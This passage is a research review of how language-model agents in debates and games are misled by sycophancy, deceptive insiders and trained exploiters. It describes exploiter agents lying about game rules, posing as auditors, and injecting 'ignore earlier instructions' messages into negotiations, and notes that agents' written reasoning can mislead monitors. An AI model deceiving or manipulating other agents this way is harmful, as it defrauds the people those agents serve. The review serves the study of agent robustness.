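Honest agents also talk one another into mistakes, so a switch to the adversary's answer doesn't prove that deception caused it. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates among three honest copies of the small model Qwen3-4B. When they disagreed at first, the correct agent gave way to bad reasoning in 35 to 40 per cent of cases. But the group's accuracy fell by less than 1 point, partly because debates ended immediately if all three agents agreed at the start. The loss was larger in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), where Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 66.7 per cent on hard questions when each rechecked its own work alone and 60.7 per cent when they debated.

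One explanation is sycophancy, which means agreeing with another party because it said something, whether or not it is right. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured it in groups of two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right:

disagreement collapse rate = such debates that don't end with everyone right / all such debates

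On everyday reasoning questions, this rate was 80 to 86 per cent for pairs of agents, and the pairs were slightly less accurate than the better of their two models working alone. Groups of three did better, with rates of 43 to 52 per cent. Calling all of these cases collapse is misleading because the rate also counts debates in which the agents never agree. A stubborn agent that refuses to accept a correct answer therefore raises the rate, as a sycophantic one does.

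Yao and colleagues tested for sycophancy more directly by having GPT-5-mini score how much each agent merely echoed the others. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. The scoring method accounts for part of this correlation, because the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

Their experiment with personas is better evidence, because it varied how agreeable the agents were. Prompts set each agent somewhere between a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and a "peacemaker", which puts harmony first. Groups usually did worst when every agent was a peacemaker. The best groups often mixed the two, although pairs of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best on the everyday questions when both were troublemakers. The effect was modest, since the best and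 worst combinations differed by at most 5.9 points.

The insider experiment gives a rough idea of how much deception adds to this. Every adversary stuck to an assigned wrong answer, so the untrained model and the trained insider differed mainly in how well they argued. The honest agents lost about 8 points when the adversary defended its wrong answer with ordinary arguments, and another 36 when the arguments were better. Conformity may still account for some of the 36 points, since a message can persuade by appealing to agreement as well as by giving reasons.

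### Who changed whose mind

An agent that changes its answer after a debate might have changed it anyway on a second look. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing debates with a control in which the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Each group consisted of three copies of the same small open model, with no adversary.

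They then replayed the responses in which an agent changed its answer, stopping the agent right after it had read the others and before it wrote any reasoning of its own, and forced it to choose an answer. If that choice matched the answer it eventually gave, the change was already fixed.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already fixed, after reading others | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
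| Changes already fixed, in the control | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Rise in unanimous wrong answers compared with the control | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Gain in accuracy over a vote on the first answers | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |

In about half or more of the changes, then, the agent had in effect picked its new answer before it wrote the explanation. A careful explanation in the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the agent checked the claim that changed its answer, so transcripts may also be less useful to a monitor.

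Other agents' reasoning influenced an agent more than their answers alone did, and on Qwen it accounted for 69 per cent of the combined influence. The same text had more effect when it was labelled as the agent's own earlier answer, and a stated record of the author's past accuracy had more effect than a professional title.

As the agents influenced one another, they increasingly made the same mistakes, which weakens the case for a vote. Batra and colleagues express this as the number of independent voters that three agents are worth:

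effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. It is 0 if they err independently, in which case they count as three voters, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together, in which case they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters on questions where they initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

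Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. An adversary that wins over one or two agents early may therefore persuade the rest with little further effort, but these debates included no adversary, so they did not test this.

### Whether the effect carries over to other tasks

The trained insider did about as much damage on four sets of questions it hadn't trained on. But all of these tests had fixed answers, and manipulation varies widely between kinds of task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 13,590 scenarios. The tasks were bargaining, debating, contributing to a shared fund, selling a product, rating candidates on a committee and sorting email. They defined manipulation as distorting, withholding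 or arranging information in a way that undermines an informed decision.

For each of the first five tasks, Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. The average correlation between tasks was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 would mean no relation. The model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales. Six models are too few to estimate any single correlation precisely, but these results don't suggest that a model that is honest in one task will be honest in another.

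In the debate task, Claude Opus 4.7 argued for the truth, another model argued for the falsehood, and three jurors rated their belief before and after. The jurors' initial beliefs affected the outcome four times as strongly as the dishonest debater's incentives, and eight times as strongly as its instructions about honesty. Zaman and colleagues summarise this by saying that prior belief outweighs the debater's skill, but they compare prior belief only with incentives and instructions. The jurors were nearly certain about most of the factual claims before the debate, so the experiment kept just 23 of 133 candidates. It therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to move an agent that is sure of its answer.

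For the other tasks, these results mostly show how readily a model manipulates, and they don't establish how readily its teammates give in. On the committee, for example, the main measure was the bias in the private ratings that the interested member made before any discussion.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Larger models are less likely to give in to a group that is wrong, mainly because they know more of the answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against a group that unanimously backed a wrong answer. Models with 27 to 72 billion parameters conformed less than 20 per cent of the time in nearly every test, while those with 3 to 14 billion ranged from almost never conforming to conforming very often. The same model could conform close to 0 per cent of the time on a task it could solve and more than 60 per cent on one it couldn't.

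Larger models tended to solve more questions alone (correlation 0.949). They also tended to conform less (correlation −0.466), as expected, but with only twelve models this could be chance. *LLMs Trust Their Own* also cites a 2026 experiment on models that read images, in which large models resisted better than small ones on simple tasks but were just as vulnerable at the limit of their competence.

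A stronger model is a more dangerous adversary. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy fell as the peers misleading it became more numerous, more capable and more long-winded. If attackers and defenders improve together, the defenders will be safer on questions they can answer alone, which are the ones where they least need a team.

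None of these experiments put a trained insider into a group of the strongest 2026 models. The fall from 68.9 to 25.4 per cent is good evidence about small models that give short answers. Leading models would probably catch a wrong calculation, but it is unknown how they would cope with an equally capable deceptive agent on a question they find hard.

### The cost of ignoring co-players

An agent that ignored its teammates' messages could not be misled by a deceptive one, but it would also miss their corrections. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that in groups of five GPT-4o agents, when at least one teammate had the right answer, agents adopted correct answers more often than they were led into errors. In Yao and colleagues' debates, three Qwen agents scored 72.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5 per cent for one working alone, although a simple vote without debate might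 have produced some of that gain.

How much an agent should defer to its co-players depends on who they are. Suppose an agent disagrees with a co-player on 100 questions and is right on 30 of them. Always switching to the co-player's answer gains 30 correct answers if the co-player is honest and right on 60, but loses 30 if it is an adversary that is always wrong. An agent that can't tell honest co-players from adversaries therefore gains by always switching only if fewer than half of its co-players are adversaries. If honest co-players are right no more often than the agent, always switching gains nothing even when everyone is honest, and the agent benefits only if it can judge which arguments are good.

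Models cannot yet reliably tell misleading input from valid corrections. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that reasoning step by step made models less likely to follow a group that was wrong, but also less likely to accept a correction from a group that was right. They tended to stick to whatever their own reasoning had first supported. Other remedies may have the same drawback, as the title of *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) suggests.

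Guarding against a deceptive team member can harm a team that doesn't have one. In Ju and colleagues' gathering game, one of the filters reduced the honest agents' success rate from 45.8 to 25.1 per cent with no insider present. Their retrained debaters didn't have this problem, and scored 71.3 per cent without an attack, slightly more than before retraining. But the training rewarded them for keeping the answers they had given in debates without an insider, and overall accuracy doesn't show how often they would still change their minds for a lone co-player who was right.

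## Whether trained exploiters beat language-model agents as they beat gridworld agents

The insider that misled three debaters did so much damage because it had trained against them. Years earlier, researchers tested cooperative gridworld agents in a similar way, by training a selfish opponent against an agent and observing what the opponent learned. Agents that had learned only to cooperate lost badly. Trained exploiters also beat several language models, but often by lying about the rules or posing as an authority, which no gridworld opponent could do.

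### Cooperators in gridworlds

In Coins, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents to raise their own score and others to raise the sum of both scores. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin, and two of them playing together earned 2 points each per game. The cooperators learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned 68 each.

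The published measures of safety and temptation imply that when a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator scored −56 and the defector 109. Those scores fit a defector that took about 41 of the cooperator's 68 coins. Each coin taken gave the defector 1 point and left the cooperator 3 points worse off, because the cooperator missed out on the coin's 1 point and received a 2-point penalty.

The result was similar in a version of Pong where the player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. Two cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth and finished with about −1 each. When a cooperator played a defector, the cooperator finished with −25 and the defector with 13.

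The cooperators had trained only with partners who shared their goal, so they had never needed a defence. They also had no memory and chose each move from the current board, which doesn't show who took whose coins earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents can't maintain cooperation without some record of what their partner has done.

They then froze one player and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own score. The new agent is the gridworld version of a trained exploiter. It learned to steal coins from an unconditional cooperator, but it learned to cooperate with the adapted version of tit-for-tat, and both players earned more.

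That version of tit-for-tat estimates how much its partner gains from each suspicious move. It simulates the next part of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the cooperative move, and adds the difference in the partner's score to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again.

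Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found a related weakness in groups of five. In their game Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody cleans a polluted river elsewhere on the map, and an agent that is cleaning can't eat apples. They gave some agents a penalty for doing better than the rest:

reward = apples eaten − β × average lead over the other players

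The formula uses apples eaten recently, and it counts an agent's lead over a player who has eaten more as zero. Hughes and colleagues describe this penalty as a simple model of guilt. Five guilty agents learned to cooperate, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. But guilt worked only if a large share of the group had it, because a selfish agent receives no penalty for staying in the field and eating the apples produced by other agents' cleaning.

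Hughes and colleagues therefore call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". This is weaker evidence than the Coins test, because they inferred exploitability from groups in which every agent was still learning, instead of freezing the guilty agents and training an opponent against them.

Agents penalized for falling behind, a simple model of envy, did better in another game, Harvest, where apples stop growing back in any area that players pick bare. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it learned to fine players who picked too many. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, so the group lost much of what it had saved. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where fining an agent doesn't show it that the river needs cleaning.

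### The same training for language models

Piche and colleagues gave language models much the same two kinds of training. They first had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own score. Every model became greedy in every game tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated some of the time at first but stopped during training. In a bargaining game without messages, they learned to demand all of every item, including items worth more to the other player.

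These models became greedy without being prompted to, and the cooperative habits from their earlier training did not prevent it. A developer who trains an agent on its owner's profits, in a market full of similar agents, could unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents usually told the truth about their hands and then demanded all ten coins anyway. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, and if both players demand all ten coins, they split them evenly. The table shows the points earned by always demanding ten coins against a partner that demands ten with a winning hand and none with a losing one.

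| Who has the winning hand | Coins to cooperator | Coins to greedy player | Cooperator's points | Greedy player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Greedy player | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 | 52.5 |

Two cooperators would average 50 points each. A player who acts greedily gains only 2.5 points a round, while the victim loses 25. The trained greedy agents averaged 50.6 points against trained cooperators, and this gain was small because of the rules of the game, not because the cooperators resisted.

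The cooperators scored 17.5 points a round, which is less than the table predicts. To score so little, they must sometimes have demanded fewer than ten coins with a winning hand. When they played each other they earned 49.9, so the player with the winning hand must nearly always have demanded everything. The greedy agents' messages or past demands seem to have changed what the cooperators asked for. The cooperators may have developed their own way of signalling during training and misread partners who didn't use it.

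| Game | Each of two cooperators | Cooperator facing a defector | Defector facing a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Pong | −1 | −25 | 13 |
| Trust-and-Split | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |

So training on the joint score produced exploitable agents in all three games. Unlike the cooperators in Coins, the language models could see both players' hands and demands from earlier rounds in their prompts, so they could have noticed that their partner took everything every time. But their training gave them no reason to act on this. Their training partners had the same goal and no reason to cheat, and retaliation usually lowers the joint score, because it takes coins away from the player who values them more.

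### A small model against GPT-OSS-120B

Those greedy agents hadn't trained against the cooperators they beat. Piche and colleagues also ran the full exploiter test, training Qwen-2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B. They set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort, so it wrote relatively little before each answer.

The exploiter did poorly at first. After about 50 training steps, or roughly 3,200 ten-round games, it began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap between them kept widening. These results are averages over three runs.

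Some of the exploiter's messages misstated the rules. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B has rock and the exploiter has scissors, the exploiter might claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore values the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. If GPT-OSS-120B then gives up all ten coins, the exploiter gains 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B misses out on 100. In one published conversation, GPT-OSS-120B accepted such a claim after working through the arithmetic without considering that its opponent might be lying.

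A similar exploiter began to profit from GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it was slow and cost about 300 dollars in model fees. One run shows that GPT-5 nano can be beaten, but not how reliably. A fraudster who expected to meet the same agent thousands of times could easily afford the 300 dollars.

As in Coins, a learner trained to exploit a frozen opponent learned to cooperate when that opponent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches reciprocity. In both settings, the selfish learner exploited its opponent only when the opponent's behavior made cheating worthwhile.

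### Attackers chosen by profit

An exploiter can also improve without any change to its weights, by searching for a better prompt. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Profit is the Red Team*, with GPT-5.2 as the attacker. The search starts from an ordinary prompt to maximise the attacker's own payoff. Each round generates three variants of each prompt, tests each variant in several games against the fixed target, and keeps the four that earned the attacker most. After five rounds, and about 60 variants at most, the attacker plays 20 new games with the best prompt.

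The search doesn't need a list of known attacks or a judge to decide whether a message is dishonest. It keeps whatever makes money.

In the main game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points. Each has a cost of 30, which it pays only if they reach a deal:

surplus = share of the 100 − 30

The two players' surpluses from any deal add up to 40, so an even split gives each player 20. If the attacker gets 95 and the target accepts 5, the attacker's surplus is 65 and the target's is −25. Refusing would have given the target a surplus of zero, so no attitude toward risk can justify accepting.

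The optimised attacker earned exactly 65 against GPT-OSS-120B in all 20 games.

| Target | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after | Target's surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

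Before the search, the attacker got little more than an even split from any of the six targets, so the targets would all have scored about the same in a test with an ordinary opponent. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B lost ten times as much as Kimi-K2.

GPT-5.2 turned down more offers than the other targets did, but the deals it accepted were worse than those of Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5. The attacker's earnings alone therefore make it look more robust than it was. For the other five targets, the two surpluses in the table add up to 40, so every game must have ended in a deal. GPT-5.2's add up to 26, which is what 13 deals in 20 games would produce. In those deals, the attacker would have averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. GPT-5.2 also lost to another copy of itself, so the attacker's advantage came from the search and not from greater ability.

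The paper mislabels the confidence intervals for these results as intervals for the attacker's gain from the search, when they are centred on the attacker's final surplus. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain is 44.5, but the printed interval runs from 65 to 65. The error matters most for GPT-5.2, whose results varied most. Its printed interval, 25.3 to 52.9, extends about 14 points either side of the surplus. The same margin around the actual gain of 18.9 gives a range of roughly 5 to 33. The search almost certainly helped the attacker, but it's unclear by how much.

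Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in games about an auction, a sale and a shared project. In the project game, each player gains 70 if the two together contribute at least 100. The attacker earned 70 against GPT-OSS-120B in every game, so it contributed nothing and GPT-OSS-120B contributed at least 100, for a loss of 30 or more. Of the six targets, GPT-OSS-120B gave up the most in all four games. Together with the Trust-and-Split result, this makes GPT-OSS-120B the model with the strongest evidence that a trained opponent can exploit it.

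### What the attackers said

One message in the bargaining game proposed 95 for the attacker and 5 for the target, with a claim that the interface displays the two shares the wrong way round. In the auction, another was a fake official notice that bids above 3 would be invalid. Others were fake instructions from an auditor or the test software for the target to accept at once. Some messages were ordinary bargaining, such as a low opening offer with a deadline.

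Wang and colleagues argue that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, which is the use of instructions in a model's input to override the instructions it already has. Their examples only partly support this. The samples for at least six of the 21 message types they describe tell the target to ignore earlier instructions, strategies or pricing rules. A security team would call that prompt injection, even if it happens during a negotiation.

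These losses probably occurred because the targets believed a false statement or obeyed an instruction they should have ignored. Too much generosity seems a less likely cause, because the targets were prompted to maximise their own payoff, and a target that accepts −25 instead of zero has failed to do so. This explanation supports the view that losses come from misread signals, whereas the cooperators in Coins and Trust-and-Split lost because they kept giving.

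It also means that a few lines of code would stop many of these attacks by rejecting any split that leaves the target with less than its costs, regardless of the message. This check would not help the cooperators in Trust-and-Split, who never fell below zero and lost only what a better partner would have given them.

### When the victim is still learning

The targets so far were frozen, so they made the same mistakes however often they lost. An agent that learns from its losses might seem safer. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this and found that learning can itself be exploited. (The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026.)

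Opponent shaping means playing in a way that influences what the other player learns. In this experiment, two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, played five consecutive games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 20 rounds long. A player scored 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each game, training adjusted one copy, the victim, toward whatever had earned it more points in that game.

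The other copy, called the shaper, was updated only after all five games, based on its total score. Its training therefore rewarded moves that lost points now but taught the victim to cooperate later. The shaper's prompt included the last pair of moves and a count of each outcome so far. The players sent each other no messages and gave each move as a single letter.

When both copies learned in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting against each other and scoring 1 point a round each. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points a round and its victim averaged 0.10. Those scores mean that by the end the victim cooperated in almost every round, while the shaper defected in about 96 per cent of rounds.

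The shaper's victim earned far less than the 1 point a round it could have secured by always defecting. An extortioner can't do this to a victim that responds sensibly, and giving in to the extortioner described earlier earns the victim more than mutual defection would.

The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the victim cooperating, and finally lowered it gradually. By that last stage the victim probably almost never defected, so it had few examples in training from which to learn that defecting would benefit it.

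The shaper's extra information doesn't explain the result. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current game, and play still ended in mutual defection. The victim's initial level of cooperation also made little difference. Victims that initially cooperated in about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of rounds all ended up scoring less than 0.1 points a round.

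Shaping can also help both players. When the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, it led its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1. So how well a learning agent does may depend on what its co-player's training rewards.

This early result, with one small model and one-letter moves, shows only that shaping is possible. Shaping mainly endangers agents whose developers keep training them on records of their interactions with others. An agent whose weights stay fixed after release can't be shaped this way, but it remains vulnerable to the kind of exploiter that beat GPT-OSS-120B.

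### Practice, reasoning and language

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split are the closest match to those in Coins, because both had trained by playing their game to maximise the joint score. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 nano and the six targets of the profit search had only prompts to guide them, while their opponents had found ways to exploit them through repeated play. Inexperience may therefore explain part of their losses, and a few hundred games against varied opponents might have taught them to distrust a partner's account of the rules.

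The results from agents that resisted an exploiter don't settle this, because those agents had both learned to retaliate and practised Trust-and-Split, while GPT-OSS-120B had done neither. The results from cooperators trained on the joint score suggest that practice alone isn't enough, but those agents had practised only with partners who shared their goal.

Piche and colleagues ran both of the models they attacked at low reasoning effort, so their results also don't show how much a higher setting would help. GPT-OSS-120B might well have caught that lie with more reasoning, since it takes only one line to recall that rock beats scissors. But an exploiter trained against the higher setting might then have found a claim that is harder to check.

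Prior training gave the language models knowledge that a gridworld agent has to learn from scratch, including the rules of rock, paper, scissors. It also let opponents attack them through language. An opponent can't persuade a gridworld agent playing Coins that the colours have been swapped, because the agent can't read. Language also makes exploits easier to find, since a search over a few dozen prompts was enough to take GPT-OSS-120B from an even split to a loss of 25.

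A gridworld exploiter has to practise against the same network it will face. Language-model agents are more exposed, because many of them run on the same few models, and anyone with an account can practise against those models in private. The victim's prompt would still differ from the one used in practice, which could make a large difference. Wang and colleagues made most of their attacks fail by adding a short list of rules to the target's prompt. They also searched for a separate attack on each target, so their results don't show whether an attack that works on one model would work on another.

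The strongest target in these experiments was GPT-5.2, which is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that withheld catering payments. Newer models may be harder to fool with a fake notice. They looked safe in the catering contracts, but their opponents there had never trained against them, and GPT-OSS-120B looked just as safe before the search began.

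## Whether helpfulness and harmlessness training causes exploitability

One explanation for why agents such as GPT-OSS-120B lose to exploiters is that helpfulness and harmlessness training made them too obliging. This part of post-training rewards a model for assisting people and avoiding harm. Brookins and DeBacker, for example, attributed GPT-4's cooperative play to training on human feedback, according to *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026).

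The explanation depends on three claims: that training rewards a model for accommodating the person it is talking to, that the model treats a co-player like a user, and that it keeps accommodating the co-player whatever happens, which lets the co-player exploit it. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an assistant might flatter its users but bargain hard with a rival's agent, and an agent might cooperate with almost everyone but stop after a single defection.

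Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether training rewards accommodation by examining the rewards or by comparing how a model treats users before and after training. Testing whether the habit carries over requires a similar comparison in a game with no user, using prompts that don't themselves encourage cooperation. Testing whether opponents profit requires an opponent that tries to exploit the model.

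### What the rewards favour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

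Here σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Any trait the preferred answers share, such as politeness or agreement, can raise the score even if it doesn't make an answer better.

Jeong (2026) argues in *M-CARE* that RLHF rewards the appearance of competent, agreeable behaviour. The paper adapts the medical case report to AI models, and Jeong attributes seven of its 20 cases to RLHF, including models that won't ask for clarification, express uncertainty or disagree. The strongest of the seven is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, after the model began praising ordinary remarks and abandoning correct positions under slight pressure. Five of the other six rely on what a single agent reported about itself. The GPT-4o case shows that feedback training can make a model more agreeable toward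 users, but it doesn't show that the model conceded more to other agents.

Helpfulness and harmlessness training might also affect an agent differently. An agent that has learned to satisfy requests might accept a co-player's demand for 95 of 100 points, while one that has learned to refuse suspicious requests might reject it. But if the second agent has also learned to avoid causing harm, it might be reluctant to punish a defector.

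In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models, built on small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Some learned from comparisons about helpfulness, some from comparisons about harmlessness, and some from both. The table shows how often the models gave the better of two answers the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

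| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, easy pairs | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary requests, hard pairs | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Adversarial pairs (average of four tests) | 26.9% | 67.0% | 27.0% |

In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer looks helpful but is misleading or poor. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deception. But the harmlessness models may just prefer whichever answer looks less helpful, which would be right in the adversarial pairs and wrong when the helpful-looking answer is better. They chose the worse answer in more than 80 per cent of the pairs for ordinary requests. They also preferred a refusal in about 94 per cent of pairs from a test in which the right response was to answer a harmless request.

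The models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness are the closest to what the developer of an ordinary assistant would use, and they did as badly on the adversarial pairs as the models trained on helpfulness alone. So a reward for helpfulness can favour an answer that only looks helpful, and adding harmlessness didn't fix this. But these were small models scoring single answers, and none of them played a game.

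### Llama-3-8B before and after tuning

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had only learned to predict text, with the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. The model processes text through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. A method called the logit lens takes the model's internal state after an earlier layer and converts it into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked at just two words:

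tendency to cooperate = P(Cooperate) / [P(Cooperate) + P(Defect)]

The prompts described the prisoner's dilemma, told the model to maximise its own payoff, and listed 5 to 24 invented earlier rounds. In the main set, both players had defected in every round. The tuned model favoured defection up to layer 23. Its tendency to cooperate then rose to 95 per cent at layer 30 before falling to 39 per cent in the final layer, which determines the output.

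In the base model, the cooperative tendency passed 60 per cent by layer 13, reached about 99 per cent around layers 27 and 28, and never dropped back. So the tendency existed before instruction tuning, which restrained it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed it from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they didn't test this.

The comparison with the base model covers only one pair of models and used an older set of prompts, drawn without a fixed random seed. The choice of prompts matters, because the tuned model's peak was about 80 per cent with an earlier set and 95 per cent with the later one. The prompts also left out the chat format that the tuned model normally receives. A base model only continues text, so its preference for the word "Cooperate" may not reflect any weighing of payoffs.

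The lens also predicts behaviour less well than Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim. They report that the final readings for three tuned models match how much those models cooperate after reasoning aloud. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative reading, 82 per cent, but it defected in almost every round when it reasoned aloud. The mistake comes from misreading their measure of distance from the textbook solution. They describe Llama-3-70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale 0 means mutual defection and 2 means full cooperation.

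### A habit tied to a word

Another of their experiments bears on whether a habit of accommodating users carries over to co-players. Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models, all instruction-tuned, cooperated with copies of themselves in every round when they answered without reasoning. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos described the game neutrally and renamed the moves Circle and Square, the three models' cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same neutral labels, the rates ranged from 0 to 39 per cent.

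A general habit of accommodating others shouldn't depend so heavily on what the moves are called, but these models seem to have responded largely to the word "Cooperate". The neutral labels also make the test harder, though, because a model has to work out from the payoffs which move helps its partner. A model that can't do this will appear selfish even if it is inclined to help.

### Seven families at three stages of training

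*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison. It tested seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using three checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each. The base checkpoint had only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned one had also learned to imitate example answers. The third was trained further, on preferences between answers in six families and on mathematical problems in the other, DeepSeekMath.

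Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds, seeing either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The table shows cooperation rates when the copies saw the last 40 rounds, averaged across all seven families and all the payoffs tested.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
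| Paying to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a costly task | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

If post-training taught models to accommodate co-players, cooperation should rise from the base to the later checkpoints. It fell in all five games.

Part of the fall may have occurred because some base models weren't responding to the payoffs. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative move more than 99 per cent of the time in these five games, whatever the payoffs. But in another game, where two players do best together by both claiming a high amount, it claimed close to the minimum. Mistral's base model contributed to the shared pool in about 48 per cent of rounds at every payoff tested, close to the rate expected from random choice. A model that ignores the payoffs isn't meaningfully generous, although it could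 be very easy to exploit.

Later checkpoints also reacted more to a long history of play. When the prompt showed 40 rounds instead of 2, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 for the fine-tuned ones and 11 for those with further training. These averages also include a trust game. Liu and colleagues suggest that if a model cooperates less after its partner defects, two copies can push each other toward mutual defection. The same reaction would protect an agent from a defector, so the lower cooperation rates may mean that training made these models harder to exploit. But they could also mean that the models became more likely to defect whatever their partners did, and games between copies can't distinguish these explanations.

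Zephyr-7B, built from Mistral's base model, comes closest to supporting the causal claim. Its contributions to the shared pool rose from 54 per cent after fine-tuning to 89 per cent after preference training. But when it could pay to benefit two other players, preference training lowered its cooperation from 27 to 15 per cent. A general tendency to give way would have raised cooperation in both games.

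### Seven checkpoints of one model

Comparing only three checkpoints can't separate the effects of different kinds of further training, so Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B, at seven checkpoints. Nvidia built it from a Qwen3 base model in six successive training stages. The table averages results across the same five games. "One-shot" means a single decision with no mention of past or future rounds. The last column is the estimated fall in cooperation, in percentage points, between the payoffs that favour cooperation most and those that favour it least, with 40 visible rounds.

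| Latest training | One-shot | 40 visible rounds | Fall as payoffs worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.4% | 46.0% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.9% | 45.5% | 12.1 |
| RLHF | 55.9% | 38.6% | 12.6 |
| Instruction following | 67.1% | 53.1% | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 54.2% | 6.8 |
| Programming | 61.4% | 53.4% | 12.6 |
| Software repair | 62.4% | 52.0% | 12.8 |

In one-shot games, fine-tuning lowered the model's cooperation rate by about 15 points and RLHF then raised it by 16, leaving it about where it was before any post-training. With 40 rounds of history, RLHF instead lowered cooperation by 7 points. Testing only one-shot decisions or only long games would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether RLHF makes agents more accommodating.

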